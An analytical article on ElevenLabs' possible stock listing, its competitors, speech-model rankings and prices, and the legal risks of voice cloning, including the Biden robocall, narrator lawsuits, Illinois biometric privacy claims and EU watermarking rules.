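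A New York listing with a smaller one in Warsaw seems most likely. ElevenLabs would need a good reason not to list in the US, where most of its investors are, especially since it is already legally an American company. London would, however, suit its image as a European success, its managers' working hours and Tandowsky's experience.

### How large ElevenLabs would be in Warsaw

ElevenLabs would be one of the biggest companies on the Warsaw exchange. In February 2026, its $11 billion valuation was equal to 39.4 billion złoty, and only 11 companies listed there were worth more, according to the Polish business site XYZ. The video game developer CD Projekt was worth 25.1 billion złoty.

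At the same exchange rate, ElevenLabs' September valuation of $22 billion is about 79 billion złoty. In February, the most valuable Warsaw-listed company without ties to the state was Santander Bank Polska, at around 62 billion złoty. Share prices have moved since, so ElevenLabs' exact rank now is uncertain. GPW values its whole main market at more than 2 trillion złoty, and ElevenLabs would be roughly 4% of that.

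Warsaw would struggle to provide enough buyers for such a company's shares. GPW says it reaches the same foreign investors as western European exchanges during an IPO, though it has an interest in attracting listings. It also says that when shareholders later sell blocks worth less than €1 billion, foreign investors have shown less interest and Polish institutions have provided most of the demand. The investors in ElevenLabs' Series A alone hold shares worth more than $3 billion at September's price. To sell them, they would need either many small sales in Warsaw or a larger market elsewhere.

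To list a company on its principal market, the Warsaw Stock Exchange (GPW) requires shareholders with less than 5% of the votes each to hold at least 25% of the shares. The minimum is 15% on a second tier with lighter requirements. A quarter of ElevenLabs would be worth $5.5 billion, but the company would not have to sell that much in the IPO, because shares already owned by staff and small investors count towards the total.

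Warsaw's advantage is its individual investors, who usually receive 10% to 20% of the shares in a Polish IPO, compared with less than 10% in western Europe. Many Poles know ElevenLabs as a national success, and a Warsaw listing would let them buy its shares on the first day. This would be good publicity and could be popular with the government, but individual investors would provide far less money than large funds could.

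The Polish state already owns a small stake in ElevenLabs. In June 2026 the state development bank BGK invested $11 million through its investment firm, Vinci, as part of the extended Series D. BGK did not disclose the size of its stake, according to Notes from Poland. But Greenberg Traurig (2026), the law firm that advised Vinci, gives the valuation as $11 billion, so the stake was about 0.1%. If Vinci paid the same price per share as the other investors, its holding was worth about $22 million by September.

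When Vinci became ElevenLabs' first Polish institutional investor, the company hardly needed the money. XYZ's *ElevenLabs deal signals push to build Poland’s AI ecosystem* argues that the deal's main purpose was AI Lab Poland, a project to connect Polish AI startups with researchers, investors and public institutions. One of Vinci's aims is to keep technology and talent in Poland, and a Warsaw listing would suit that aim. The Polish state also controls the company that runs the Warsaw exchange. But Vinci owns only 0.1% of ElevenLabs, so it cannot force the company to list there.

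## Competitors and the price of synthetic speech

If ElevenLabs lists in mid-2029, it will first face another two and a half years of price competition. The fall in its speech prices so far is not encouraging. A $99 monthly subscription bought about two and a half times as much speech in November 2026 as in March 2025. But its price for phone agents hardly changed over the same period, which matters more for a listing than any ranking of voices.

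### The rivals

Google and OpenAI sell synthetic speech alongside their general AI models. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, reports that Google put two new text-to-speech models on its cloud platform on 23 September 2026. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 five days later. The better Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, speaks 130 languages, offers more than 2,000 ready-made voices and can clone a voice from a 30-second sample. Google also has models for transcription, translation and voice agents, as well as Gemini itself, so unlike ElevenLabs it could supply every AI model that a restaurant's phone agent needs.

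OpenAI competes mainly through speech-to-speech models. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, overtook it on one speech-to-speech index in October, Riley (2026) reported for the technology site SiliconANGLE. OpenAI has also sold a text-to-speech model, TTS-1, since November 2023, though Sacra still writes that it has no dedicated voice product.

According to Dina, who calls Alibaba's Qwen open-source, Bloomberg named Qwen as a competitor when it covered Staniszewski's IPO remarks. Qwen competes with ElevenLabs in two ways. Some Qwen speech models are open-weight, so a business can run them on its own computers and pay nothing per character. Alibaba sells its best speech models through an API, much as ElevenLabs does.

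The specialists include Cartesia, Deepgram, Speechify, Inworld and Fish Audio. Fish Audio, a Palo Alto company, gives away open-weight models and sells stronger ones. On 2 December it released S3 Pro, which is aimed at businesses whose agents read out names, addresses and account numbers. *Fish Audio's S3 Pro ranks first on a voice AI pronunciation benchmark* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of "St.", which a person reads as "Street" or "Saint" without thinking, while a speech model has to work it out from the rest of the sentence.

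### How votes become a score

The best-known ranking of speech models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Listeners hear two recordings of the same text, without knowing which models made them, and pick one. Most of the votes come from a paid panel, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, and the panel for English consists of native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

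Artificial Analysis then looks for the set of scores that best explains all the votes. It uses the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which only the gap between two scores matters:

chance that a listener prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If model A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with model B, the best estimate is that A scores 100 points higher. If B also beats model C 64 times in 100, A should score about 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time, even if no listener has compared the two. One model's score is fixed at 1,000, and the others are measured relative to it.

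The scores are estimates that become more precise as votes come in. In early August 2026, a new model with about 1,600 votes had a margin of error of roughly 16 points, and one with 7,000 votes had a margin of 11.

### How far ahead Eleven v4 is

ElevenLabs' previous model, Eleven v3, lost its place near the top of the ranking within two months.

| Date in 2026 | First place | Score | Eleven v3 |
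|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max (Inworld) | 1,208 | Third, with 1,176 |
| 22 June | Fun-Realtime-TTS (Alibaba) | 1,224 | Outside the top five |
| 20 July | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus (Alibaba) | 1,237 | Not reported |
| 2 August | Simba 3.2 (Speechify) | 1,229 | Tenth, with 1,173 |

The July result comes from 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026), a Chinese report on the model's launch, and the August ones from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. Eleven v3's score barely changed between June and August, but the model fell seven places because better ones arrived.

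Simba 3.2 and Alibaba's model effectively tied for first place in August, because Simba's two-point lead was within the margin of error. Simba's 56-point lead over Eleven v3 was well outside that margin but still modest, since it means 58% of listeners would choose Simba over Eleven v3.

Staniszewski and Dabkowski announced Eleven v4 on 28 September as "Ranked #1 by Artificial Analysis". The rank alone does not show whether v4's lead was larger than the margin of error. If v4 and the runner-up each had a margin of 16 points, v4 would have needed a lead of roughly 23 points to be clearly better, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons between the two. The leading models were close together all summer, so it is quite possible that v4's lead was smaller.

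At about the same time, 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, a brief Chinese news item, put Alibaba's newer Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS first with a score of 1,177. Both companies may have been right, because Artificial Analysis runs two contests: one in which each model uses its supplier's own voices, and another in which every model clones the same recorded speakers. Alibaba's score came from the second and can't be compared with scores from the first.

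ElevenLabs also reports that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in its own blind tests. That corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo points, which in August was the gap between first place and 59th. v4 probably wasn't that far ahead of the best rivals in ordinary speech. More likely, ElevenLabs tested it against weaker models, or on texts that call for strong emotion, which is v4's speciality.

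Other tests favour other companies. Deutscher reports that Google's two new models came first and second on a benchmark from the startup Hume AI, though Hume's founder, Alan Cowen, was one of the two Google employees who announced the models. S3 Pro leads Artificial Analysis's pronunciation test, in which reviewers judged that it pronounced 95.8% of difficult words and phrases correctly. Vapi's *ElevenLabs Eleven v3*, part of an index of how human synthetic voices sound, ranked that model first in June but gave its likely rank as anywhere from first to fifth. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a much larger study, which collected 785,000 ratings of synthetic speech and found that different models led in different areas and none was best at everything.

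Fish Audio has complained that public rankings use short, simple sentences and that suppliers tune their models to the tests. It has an obvious interest in criticizing the rankings, but the first point is fair, since a pleasant ten-second clip is little evidence of how well a model can narrate a long audiobook. For an IPO, the order of the top few models matters less than how quickly it changes. ElevenLabs can probably return to first place with each major release, but it can't count on staying there for a year.

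### Prices on one basis

Suppliers charge by the character, the minute, the token or the month. The table below converts their prices to dollars per million characters, and to cents per minute at Artificial Analysis's assumed speaking rate of 825 characters a minute. ElevenLabs assumes about 1,000 characters a minute, so it equates its price for v4 with 8 cents a minute.

| Model | Price per million characters | Per minute | Score in August |
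|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | $80 | 6.6¢ | Not yet released |
| Eleven v3 | $80 | 6.6¢ | 1,173 |
| Sonic 3.5 (Cartesia) | $49 | 4.0¢ | 1,202 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | $40 | 3.3¢ | Not yet released |
| Aura-2 (Deepgram) | $27 to $30 | 2.2¢ to 2.5¢ | Not ranked |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus (Alibaba) | $27.60 | 2.3¢ | 1,227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google) | $18.30 | 1.5¢ | 1,212 |
| TTS-1 (OpenAI) | $15 | 1.2¢ | 1,083 |
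| S2.1 Pro (Fish Audio) | $15 | 1.2¢ | 1,139 |
| Simba 3.2 (Speechify) | $10 | 0.8¢ | 1,229 |
| Kokoro 82M (open-weight, hosted) | $0.65 | 0.05¢ | 1,055 |

ElevenLabs' prices are from November 2026. Deepgram's are from June, when LiveKit, a platform for building voice agents, resold its model. The rest are from August, so some may have changed since. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS at a preview rate until 31 December, with $0.50 per million text tokens and a separate charge for audio. The text costs only about 12 cents per million characters, so the audio must account for nearly all of the cost.

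Large companies do not always charge less than ElevenLabs. Artificial Analysis worked out that reading text aloud with GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI's conversation model, cost about $192 per million characters, more than twice the price of Eleven v4. Few customers would use the model for that, but the price suggests that speech-to-speech models are still expensive to run or that OpenAI sees no need to sell them cheaply.

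ElevenLabs has cut its own prices repeatedly. According to ElevenLabs' *API Pricing*, its $99 Pro plan included 500 minutes of its best speech in March 2025, or about $198 per million characters. That plan now costs $80 per million characters, a fall of 60% in twenty months. Flexprice, a billing software company, listed the Business plan for large subscribers in November 2025 at $1,320 for 11 million characters, or $120 per million. A year later that price had fallen by a third, also to $80. The latest cut, from $100 to $80, came after early August. ElevenLabs also cut the price of music generated through its API by up to half in May.

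Sacra's claim that ElevenLabs costs five times as much per minute as Cartesia is out of date. It was close in early 2025, when ElevenLabs cost about four times as much. Eleven v4 now costs 1.6 times as much as Cartesia's Sonic 3.5, and v4 Turbo is slightly cheaper than Sonic.

Rivals have not cut their prices as sharply. Cartesia charges the same for Sonic 3.5 as for the previous version, and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS costs twice as much as Google's December 2025 Flash model. Cheap synthetic speech has existed for years, but in 2026 some of it became better than the expensive kind. By August, the top-ranked model cost a tenth of what ElevenLabs then charged for Eleven v3.

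Yet customers have paid ElevenLabs more than a competitor charged for speech that listeners rated about the same. Its fast model, Flash v2.5, scored 1,081 and OpenAI's TTS-1 scored 1,083, but in August Flash cost $50 per million characters and TTS-1 cost $15. Buyers were presumably paying for Flash's speed, particular voices or voice cloning. ElevenLabs can lose first place in a listening test and keep many of its customers, although its price cuts suggest that it does not want to rely on this.

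### A bill for 100 million characters a month

Suppose a publisher of audio articles generates 100 million characters a month, or about 2,000 hours of speech.

| Choice | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | $8,000 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | $4,000 |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | $1,500 |
| Kokoro, hosted by another company | $65 |
| An open-weight model on rented computers | About $5,300 |

The last figure depends on some guesses. A month has about 730 hours, so the publisher needs an average of about three streams of speech at once, and perhaps fifteen at busy times. Two rented graphics processors at $1.50 an hour each should handle that with a small model, and would cost about $2,200 a month. A quarter of the time of a $150,000-a-year engineer adds $3,100 a month. Without the engineer, the publisher would pay less than it would for v4 Turbo, but somebody has to update and repair the model.

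Kokoro's hosted price of $65 is a better guide to the cost of computing alone, because the host spreads the cost of its machines and staff over many customers. But Kokoro is a tiny model, and listeners would prefer Eleven v3 to it about two times in three. Fish Audio's S2 Pro, the best open-weight model in August, would win 43% of its comparisons with Eleven v3. It is larger and would cost more to run, and a business would have to check that its licence allows commercial use. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 TTS scored only 915, so the Qwen models that customers can run themselves were a much weaker threat that summer than the ones Alibaba sells.

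Running a model in-house therefore makes little sense at this volume, unless the publisher already employs the right engineers or can't send its text to an outside company. It makes much more sense at ten times the volume, because the bill for v4 would rise to $80,000 while the engineer's time might hardly change. Customers that large are also the most likely to have negotiated a discount from ElevenLabs. Open models are improving quickly. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) started in September partly to track how many were coming out.

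The publisher could save most easily by moving to Fish Audio, which would cut its bill by $6,500 a month. A customer that runs phone agents has less to gain. If its agents speak for half of each call, 100 million characters fill about 242,000 minutes of calls, which cost $19,400 at ElevenLabs' rate of 8 cents a minute, before language model fees. ElevenLabs would charge $4,000 for the speech and about $900 for the transcription if the customer bought them separately at list price. The remaining $14,500 covers turn-taking, running the calls and ElevenLabs' profit. If a rival supplied the speech for free, the customer would save only about a fifth of its bill.

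### Staniszewski's answer to the AI labs

In July 2026, on stage in Paris, Jason Calacanis asked Staniszewski how ElevenLabs would outlast the AI companies whose models it pays to use. According to The Next Web, he answered that customers can choose any language model. He also cited the company's research, which relies more on model design than on size, its audio data labelled by its own contractors, its products for particular industries, and its collection of voices and integrations. ElevenLabs is also exploring its own language models as a safeguard.

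Letting customers choose the language model helps ElevenLabs compete with OpenAI and Google, since neither has much reason to help a customer use the other's model. It helps less against LiveKit, which also sells developers a choice of voices, including those from Cartesia, Deepgram and ElevenLabs.

The summer's rankings cast doubt on Staniszewski's confidence in research and data. Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski* summarises a 2025 interview in which he argued that carefully labelled data would be easier to defend than model design alone. But within months of Eleven v3's release, at least nine models from several companies had overtaken it. Staniszewski conceded in Paris that some competitors try to distil ElevenLabs' data, which generally means training a model on the output of someone else's. He said the company can slow this down, which suggests that its data gives it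 little more than a head start.

ElevenLabs argues more broadly that it gains from owning the models and the product and employing the engineers who install it. It says that improved models reach customers immediately and that problems found in real calls help it improve the models. This is plausible, and an outside platform would find it hard to copy, but the published evidence is limited. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that v4 Turbo starts speaking in 150 milliseconds, compared with 262 to 814 for competing models, but these figures are for speech models, not whole agents. A customer can also buy v4 Turbo by itself and use it on another platform. A proper test would compare calls made with the same model on ElevenAgents and on a rival platform, but ElevenLabs has not published one.

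### Changing the voice and changing the platform

Replacing a speech model can take minutes. The sample request in Cloudflare's *Eleven v3* is short and specifies the model with one name, followed by a code for the voice. ElevenLabs also advertises its Realtime models as compatible with OpenAI's Realtime service, so that developers can switch from OpenAI without rewriting much software, though they could presumably switch back just as easily.

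The voice itself gives customers a stronger reason to stay. A publisher can't easily change narrators halfway through an audiobook series, and a business that uses ElevenLabs' licensed Michael Caine voice may not find it elsewhere. But a company that owns the recordings of its brand voice can clone it again with another supplier. Artificial Analysis, for example, has competing models imitate the same eight English speakers.

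An agent platform is harder to leave because the customer does so much of the setup. An insurer has to connect the agent to its policy records and phone system, write instructions for hundreds of situations, test them and get its compliance staff to approve the result. If it switches platforms, it has to repeat most of that while customers keep calling. Each extra channel adds to the work, and ElevenLabs says the number of companies rolling out agents across several channels doubled between February and September.

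In November the company announced more features that could tie customers in, including Memory, a marketplace and fine-tuning of language models on a customer's calls, as Murphy reports. If an insurer can't take its tuned model or its agents' memories with it, leaving will get harder each year. Large customers know this, and some will ask before signing for the right to export both.

How long customers stay is still unknown. ElevenLabs reports how fast its agents business is growing but not how many customers leave or reduce their spending. Many of the largest deployments began in 2026 and may not yet have come up for renewal.

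Prices give some indirect evidence. In March 2025 the $99 plan included 1,100 minutes of agent conversation, or 9 cents a minute. It now includes 1,238 minutes, or 8 cents a minute. That is an 11% drop, while the price of the best speech on the same plan fell by 60%. The current agent price excludes language model fees, and if the older price included them, agents may not have become cheaper at all.

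ElevenLabs is therefore unlikely to maintain its current speech prices until it goes public. If they keep falling by a third a year, as they did for Business subscribers, a million characters will cost about $36 in November 2028, and customers will have to buy 50% more speech each year to keep speech revenue from falling. Agent prices are more likely to hold. The main risk to them is that Google or OpenAI sells a complete agent for little more than it costs to run, which either could afford to do for longer than ElevenLabs could.

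## Voice cloning, consent and the law

ElevenLabs would also have to describe the legal risks of voice cloning in its prospectus. These are harder for investors to quantify than the fall in speech prices, which they can roughly forecast. Fines under the current rules look small next to the company's revenue. A lawsuit in Illinois is more serious because the plaintiffs want a court to order the company to destroy or retrain the speech models it sells.

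### Early misuse and the Biden robocall

Within days of the release of ElevenLabs' first model in January 2023, users of the message board 4chan posted fake recordings of celebrities reading racist and violent texts. The company responded by limiting voice cloning to paying customers, who are easier to identify. In February the journalist Joseph Cox cloned his own voice with ElevenLabs and used the clone to pass his bank's telephone identity check.

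On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. Neither penalty was against ElevenLabs, which suspended the account used to make the recording.

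In December 2024 the security firm Recorded Future reported that a Russian campaign against European support for Ukraine had very likely used ElevenLabs to narrate fake news videos. Its operators wanted fluent narration without a Russian accent and did not need to copy anyone's voice. Any customer can get such narration from ElevenLabs' ready-made voices, so checks on cloning would not have stopped the campaign.

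Later fakes are harder to trace to a particular company. In mid-2025 somebody used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact foreign ministers, and American officials did not name the software. Investigators usually need a copy of the audio to identify the tool, and few phone scam victims record the call. The few documented cases are therefore a poor guide to how often criminals use ElevenLabs.

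### What the safeguards can stop

ElevenLabs asks for proof of consent only for its professional clones. The speaker has to read an on-screen text aloud, and the system compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. For an instant clone, the customer ticks a box to confirm they have the right to use the voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six cloning products by trying to copy voices from public recordings. ElevenLabs and three others made the clones without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. ElevenLabs may have tightened its rules since then, but a tick box won't stop someone who is willing to lie. The reading test is much better, though a fraudster could try to pass it with a clone made on another company's software.

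The company also keeps a list of voices that nobody may clone. The list began in early 2024 with the candidates in that year's American and British elections. That May, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 times with each of six tools to generate false statements in the voices of well-known politicians, and 193 of the 240 attempts produced convincing audio. ElevenLabs did best and was the only tool to block the American and British politicians, but it still imitated those from the EU. The list can't protect people who aren't on it, such as someone whose voice a scammer clones to ask their grandparents for bail money.

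ElevenLabs says it can trace audio to the account that produced it. This helps the police and lets the company ban a customer who misuses a voice, but only after the damage is done. The account may also fail to identify the person if they used a stolen card or a throwaway email address.

Detection tools are for people who have a suspicious clip but no access to ElevenLabs' records. ElevenLabs' *Audio Detector* describes the two kinds the company offers. One looks for a mark that the company added to the audio. The other, a classifier, estimates from the sound alone whether ElevenLabs' models produced it. When Wired ran the Biden recording through the classifier, it put the likelihood at 84%. The classifier was right, but a newspaper would hesitate to print an accusation on those odds. Classifiers also vary widely in accuracy. In 2024, NPR tested several companies' detectors on 84 short clips.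 Pindrop's got three wrong, while another got about half wrong.

### The narrators who settled

In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in Delaware. According to *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024), they said that two of ElevenLabs' standard voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were clones of their own and that customers could use them for free. Two authors and a publisher joined the suit. The plaintiffs alleged that ElevenLabs had misused the narrators' voices, got around copy protection and removed copyright information.

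The parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs settled after mediation in August 2025. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) called it the first settlement among 48 copyright suits against AI companies. The *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) prevents the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again and leaves each side to pay its own lawyers. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to estimate what another settlement would cost. The judge did not decide whether ElevenLabs may train on such recordings.

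The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a smaller voice company than ElevenLabs, accusing it of selling clones of their voices. Lovo's employees had hired them through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. In July 2025 a New York judge let their claims for breach of contract and misuse of their voices proceed but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). If other courts agree, state laws that protect a person's identity pose a greater legal risk to ElevenLabs than copyright law does.

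The voice actors suing Lovo may collect very little. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $245,224, and the judge paused the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). ElevenLabs has hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which makes it a far more attractive company to sue.

### The Illinois lawsuit

Seven Illinois journalists and narrators sued ElevenLabs in Chicago on 11 May 2026. They include Carol Marin, a broadcaster for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They also sued eight other companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies them by voice.

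The plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, argues that to learn to imitate many speakers, a speech model has to extract the features that make each voice different. The firm says those features are a voiceprint whether they are stored in a separate file or spread through the model's parameters. It also quotes ElevenLabs' own privacy documents, in which the company concedes that the law may treat customers' voice data as biometric.

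The plaintiffs have no direct evidence that ElevenLabs used their recordings. They infer it from the kind of audio that voice models need, the public availability of their work and ElevenLabs' refusal to identify its sources. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reports that Apple's lawyers have attacked the same weakness in the case against Apple, saying the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". The objection is strong at this stage, but it would lose its force if the judge let the plaintiffs see ElevenLabs' training records.

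ElevenLabs could also argue that it never used the recordings to identify anybody. Meta made a similar argument in an older case, saying that BIPA does not cover "mere voice recordings". The judge refused to end that case before trial, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* adds that the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a form that could identify the plaintiff. This question could be awkward for ElevenLabs, because the list of numbers that a cloning system such as CosyVoice 2 uses to summarise a speaker looks much like a voiceprint, even if its purpose is imitation.

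BIPA sets damages of $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The plaintiffs seek separate damages under each of five parts of the law, for a maximum of $25,000 per person. Nobody outside the company knows how many people the case could cover. The complaint suggests that ElevenLabs used recordings of hundreds of thousands of speakers. If there were 300,000 speakers, half of them American, and Illinois were represented in proportion to its population, about 5,600 people would qualify.

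| People covered | One negligent violation each | One reckless violation each | Five reckless violations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| 5,600 | $5.6 million | $28 million | $140 million |
| 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million | $1.25 billion |

ElevenLabs could afford most of these amounts. Companies usually settle such cases for less than the maximum, though Facebook paid about $650 million and Google $100 million in earlier cases cited in the complaint.

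The cost of meeting the demand to destroy or retrain the models is harder to estimate. The complaint names the models up to Eleven v3. ElevenLabs has since released v4, which it says has an entirely new architecture, but that would not help the company much if v4 was trained on the same recordings. A court might hesitate to order such a drastic remedy, but the possibility gives the plaintiffs leverage in settlement talks, especially if ElevenLabs wants to resolve the case before an IPO.

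In late August the nine lawsuits were still spread among seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. Google and Meta had asked the courts to dismiss theirs, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Cases like these often take years, so this one could easily still be open when ElevenLabs writes its prospectus.

### Licensed celebrities and licensed music

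ElevenLabs has taken more care with famous voices. Its Iconic Marketplace, which opened in November 2025, offers voices including those of Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey, Maya Angelou and Alan Turing. Customers need approval from the actor or estate to use a voice commercially, and the actor or estate receives a share of the revenue. McConaughey is also an investor in ElevenLabs.

ElevenLabs took a similar approach to music, launching Eleven Music in August 2025 with licences already in place. It now has agreements with the publisher Kobalt, the distributor Believe and Merlin, which represents independent labels. Its competitors Suno and Udio launched without licences, and the big record companies sued them, as Music Business Worldwide reports. In November 2026 the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's rights also sued Suno, demanding hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Law360's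 *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

Licences have not held Suno back commercially so far. It reported $300 million in annual revenue in February 2026, close to ElevenLabs' total ARR two months earlier. But a company preparing for an IPO has good reason to prefer lower music sales without the lawsuits.

ElevenLabs said that it trained its music model on licensed data, but the Illinois plaintiffs note in their complaint that it has never said the same about its speech models. They also argue that a company able to obtain Michael Caine's consent could have asked a Chicago audiobook narrator. That argument has some merit, but asking one celebrity to license a recognisable voice is much easier than finding every speaker in a huge collection of recordings. The difficulty may explain why ElevenLabs did not ask, but it does not make the omission lawful.

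### Marking synthetic audio in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Companies do not have to mark older recordings, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

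*ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* (Dina, 2026) gives 2 December as ElevenLabs' deadline for marking its output. That date is right for the products it sold before August. But the company released Eleven v4 on 28 September, and if regulators treat v4 as a new system, ElevenLabs had to mark v4's output from that day. The company could argue that v4 is only a new version of a service already on the market.

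ElevenLabs began watermarking audio with Google DeepMind's SynthID in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). SynthID turns the sound into a spectrogram, makes small changes to it in a hidden pattern, and turns it back into a sound wave. The changes are at frequencies where louder sounds cover them, so people can't hear them, but a detector built to look for the pattern can find them. A metadata label would be simpler, but anyone can delete it.

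ElevenLabs says that the watermark survives trimming, speeding up or converting a clip to another format. Playing the clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on another phone is a harsher test, because the room adds echo and noise. A telephone line also removes most sound above about 3,400 hertz, including any part of the watermark in that range. In 2025 Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of interference, and none survived them all. SynthID was not among the nine, so its resistance to such interference remains unproven. Even a perfect watermark would have been of little use to the voters in New Hampshire, because they had no detector to check the call.

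At first ElevenLabs watermarked only speech generated by free users or through a few paid features. It planned to extend the watermark to every subscription and audio product during July, according to its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* (2026). If it kept to that plan, it met the December deadline four months early, and v4 carried the watermark from its launch.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice on marking, and for companies that sign it, regulators will concentrate on whether they follow the code, as the European Commission explains. In November, the European Commission (2026) listed OpenAI, Google, Synthesia and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI among the signatories, but not ElevenLabs. This doesn't mean that ElevenLabs is breaking the law, but the company may have to show regulators in some other way that its watermark is good enough.

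The Act also requires companies to design voice agents so that callers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, states that the December extension did not apply to this duty, so the duty has been in force since August. If Staniszewski is right that people will soon assume they are talking to an AI, the exception may one day cover most calls. For now, a restaurant is safer if its agent tells callers it is an AI.

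The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Three percent of ElevenLabs' estimated revenue for the past year is about $15 million to $16 million, slightly less than €15 million. If its revenue reached $1.25 billion in 2028, the maximum would be about $37 million. A first fine would probably be much lower.

### American rules on voices and calls

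The United States has no general federal law against copying a person's voice. The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of themselves, but it was still a Senate bill in mid-2026, according to *Voice Cloning Lawsuit 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor VoxBooster. Until Congress acts, ElevenLabs has to follow a different set of rules in each state.

Two sections of New York's Civil Rights Law protect people against commercial use of their voice, and the judge in the Lovo case pointed the actors towards them, as Gatto explains in *Voices on Trial*. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further by also covering anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. ElevenLabs can reply that most customers use its software lawfully. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s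 ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that Elvis Presley's estate has now invoked the act against Suno. A ruling on how far the act reaches AI companies would also matter to ElevenLabs.

Federal law restricts calls made with AI voices. Less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A business therefore generally needs a person's consent before an AI agent calls them, and written consent if the agent is selling something. This requirement does not apply to agents that only answer calls.

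People who receive an illegal call can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A shop whose agent made 100,000 sales calls without consent could owe $50 million. The shop would normally be responsible, not ElevenLabs, but lawyers may sue ElevenLabs too if it was closely involved in placing the calls. ElevenLabs' agents handle 15 million conversations a week. If one in a thousand were an illegal call, claims would grow by $7.5 million a week at $500 each. The company does not publish how many of its conversations are outgoing calls, which investors would need to know to judge this risk.

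### Retraining, scandals and the value of trust

A rough estimate of the cost of replacing ElevenLabs' training data can start from Alibaba's CosyVoice 2, which was trained on about 167,000 hours of speech. Commissioning that much speech would cost $42 million to $67 million at the $250 to $400 per finished hour that the Illinois complaint gives for audiobook narration. ElevenLabs would need more speech to cover over 90 languages, although licensing existing recordings might be cheaper. The expense would be large, but the company could afford it, having raised $500 million in February.

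The lost time would do more harm, because rivals can overtake a speech model within months, and a company that had to withdraw its models and train new ones could permanently lose customers. Nobody can estimate those losses without knowing which recordings a court would exclude and how long retraining would take. The damage from a scandal is just as hard to estimate. If a fake recording made with ElevenLabs disrupted an election during the IPO roadshow, the company might have to postpone the offering even if it had broken no law.

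ElevenLabs presents its care over rights as a reason to buy from it. It advertised its music model as "suitable for commercial use" because the training data was licensed, which matters to advertising agencies that don't want record companies to sue their clients. Karine Peters of T.Capital, Deutsche Telekom's investment arm, said when it invested that for voice "the bar for quality, latency and security is extremely high". Deutsche Telekom is both a customer and a shareholder, so it has an interest in praising ElevenLabs, but as a telephone company it also has reason to care about security.

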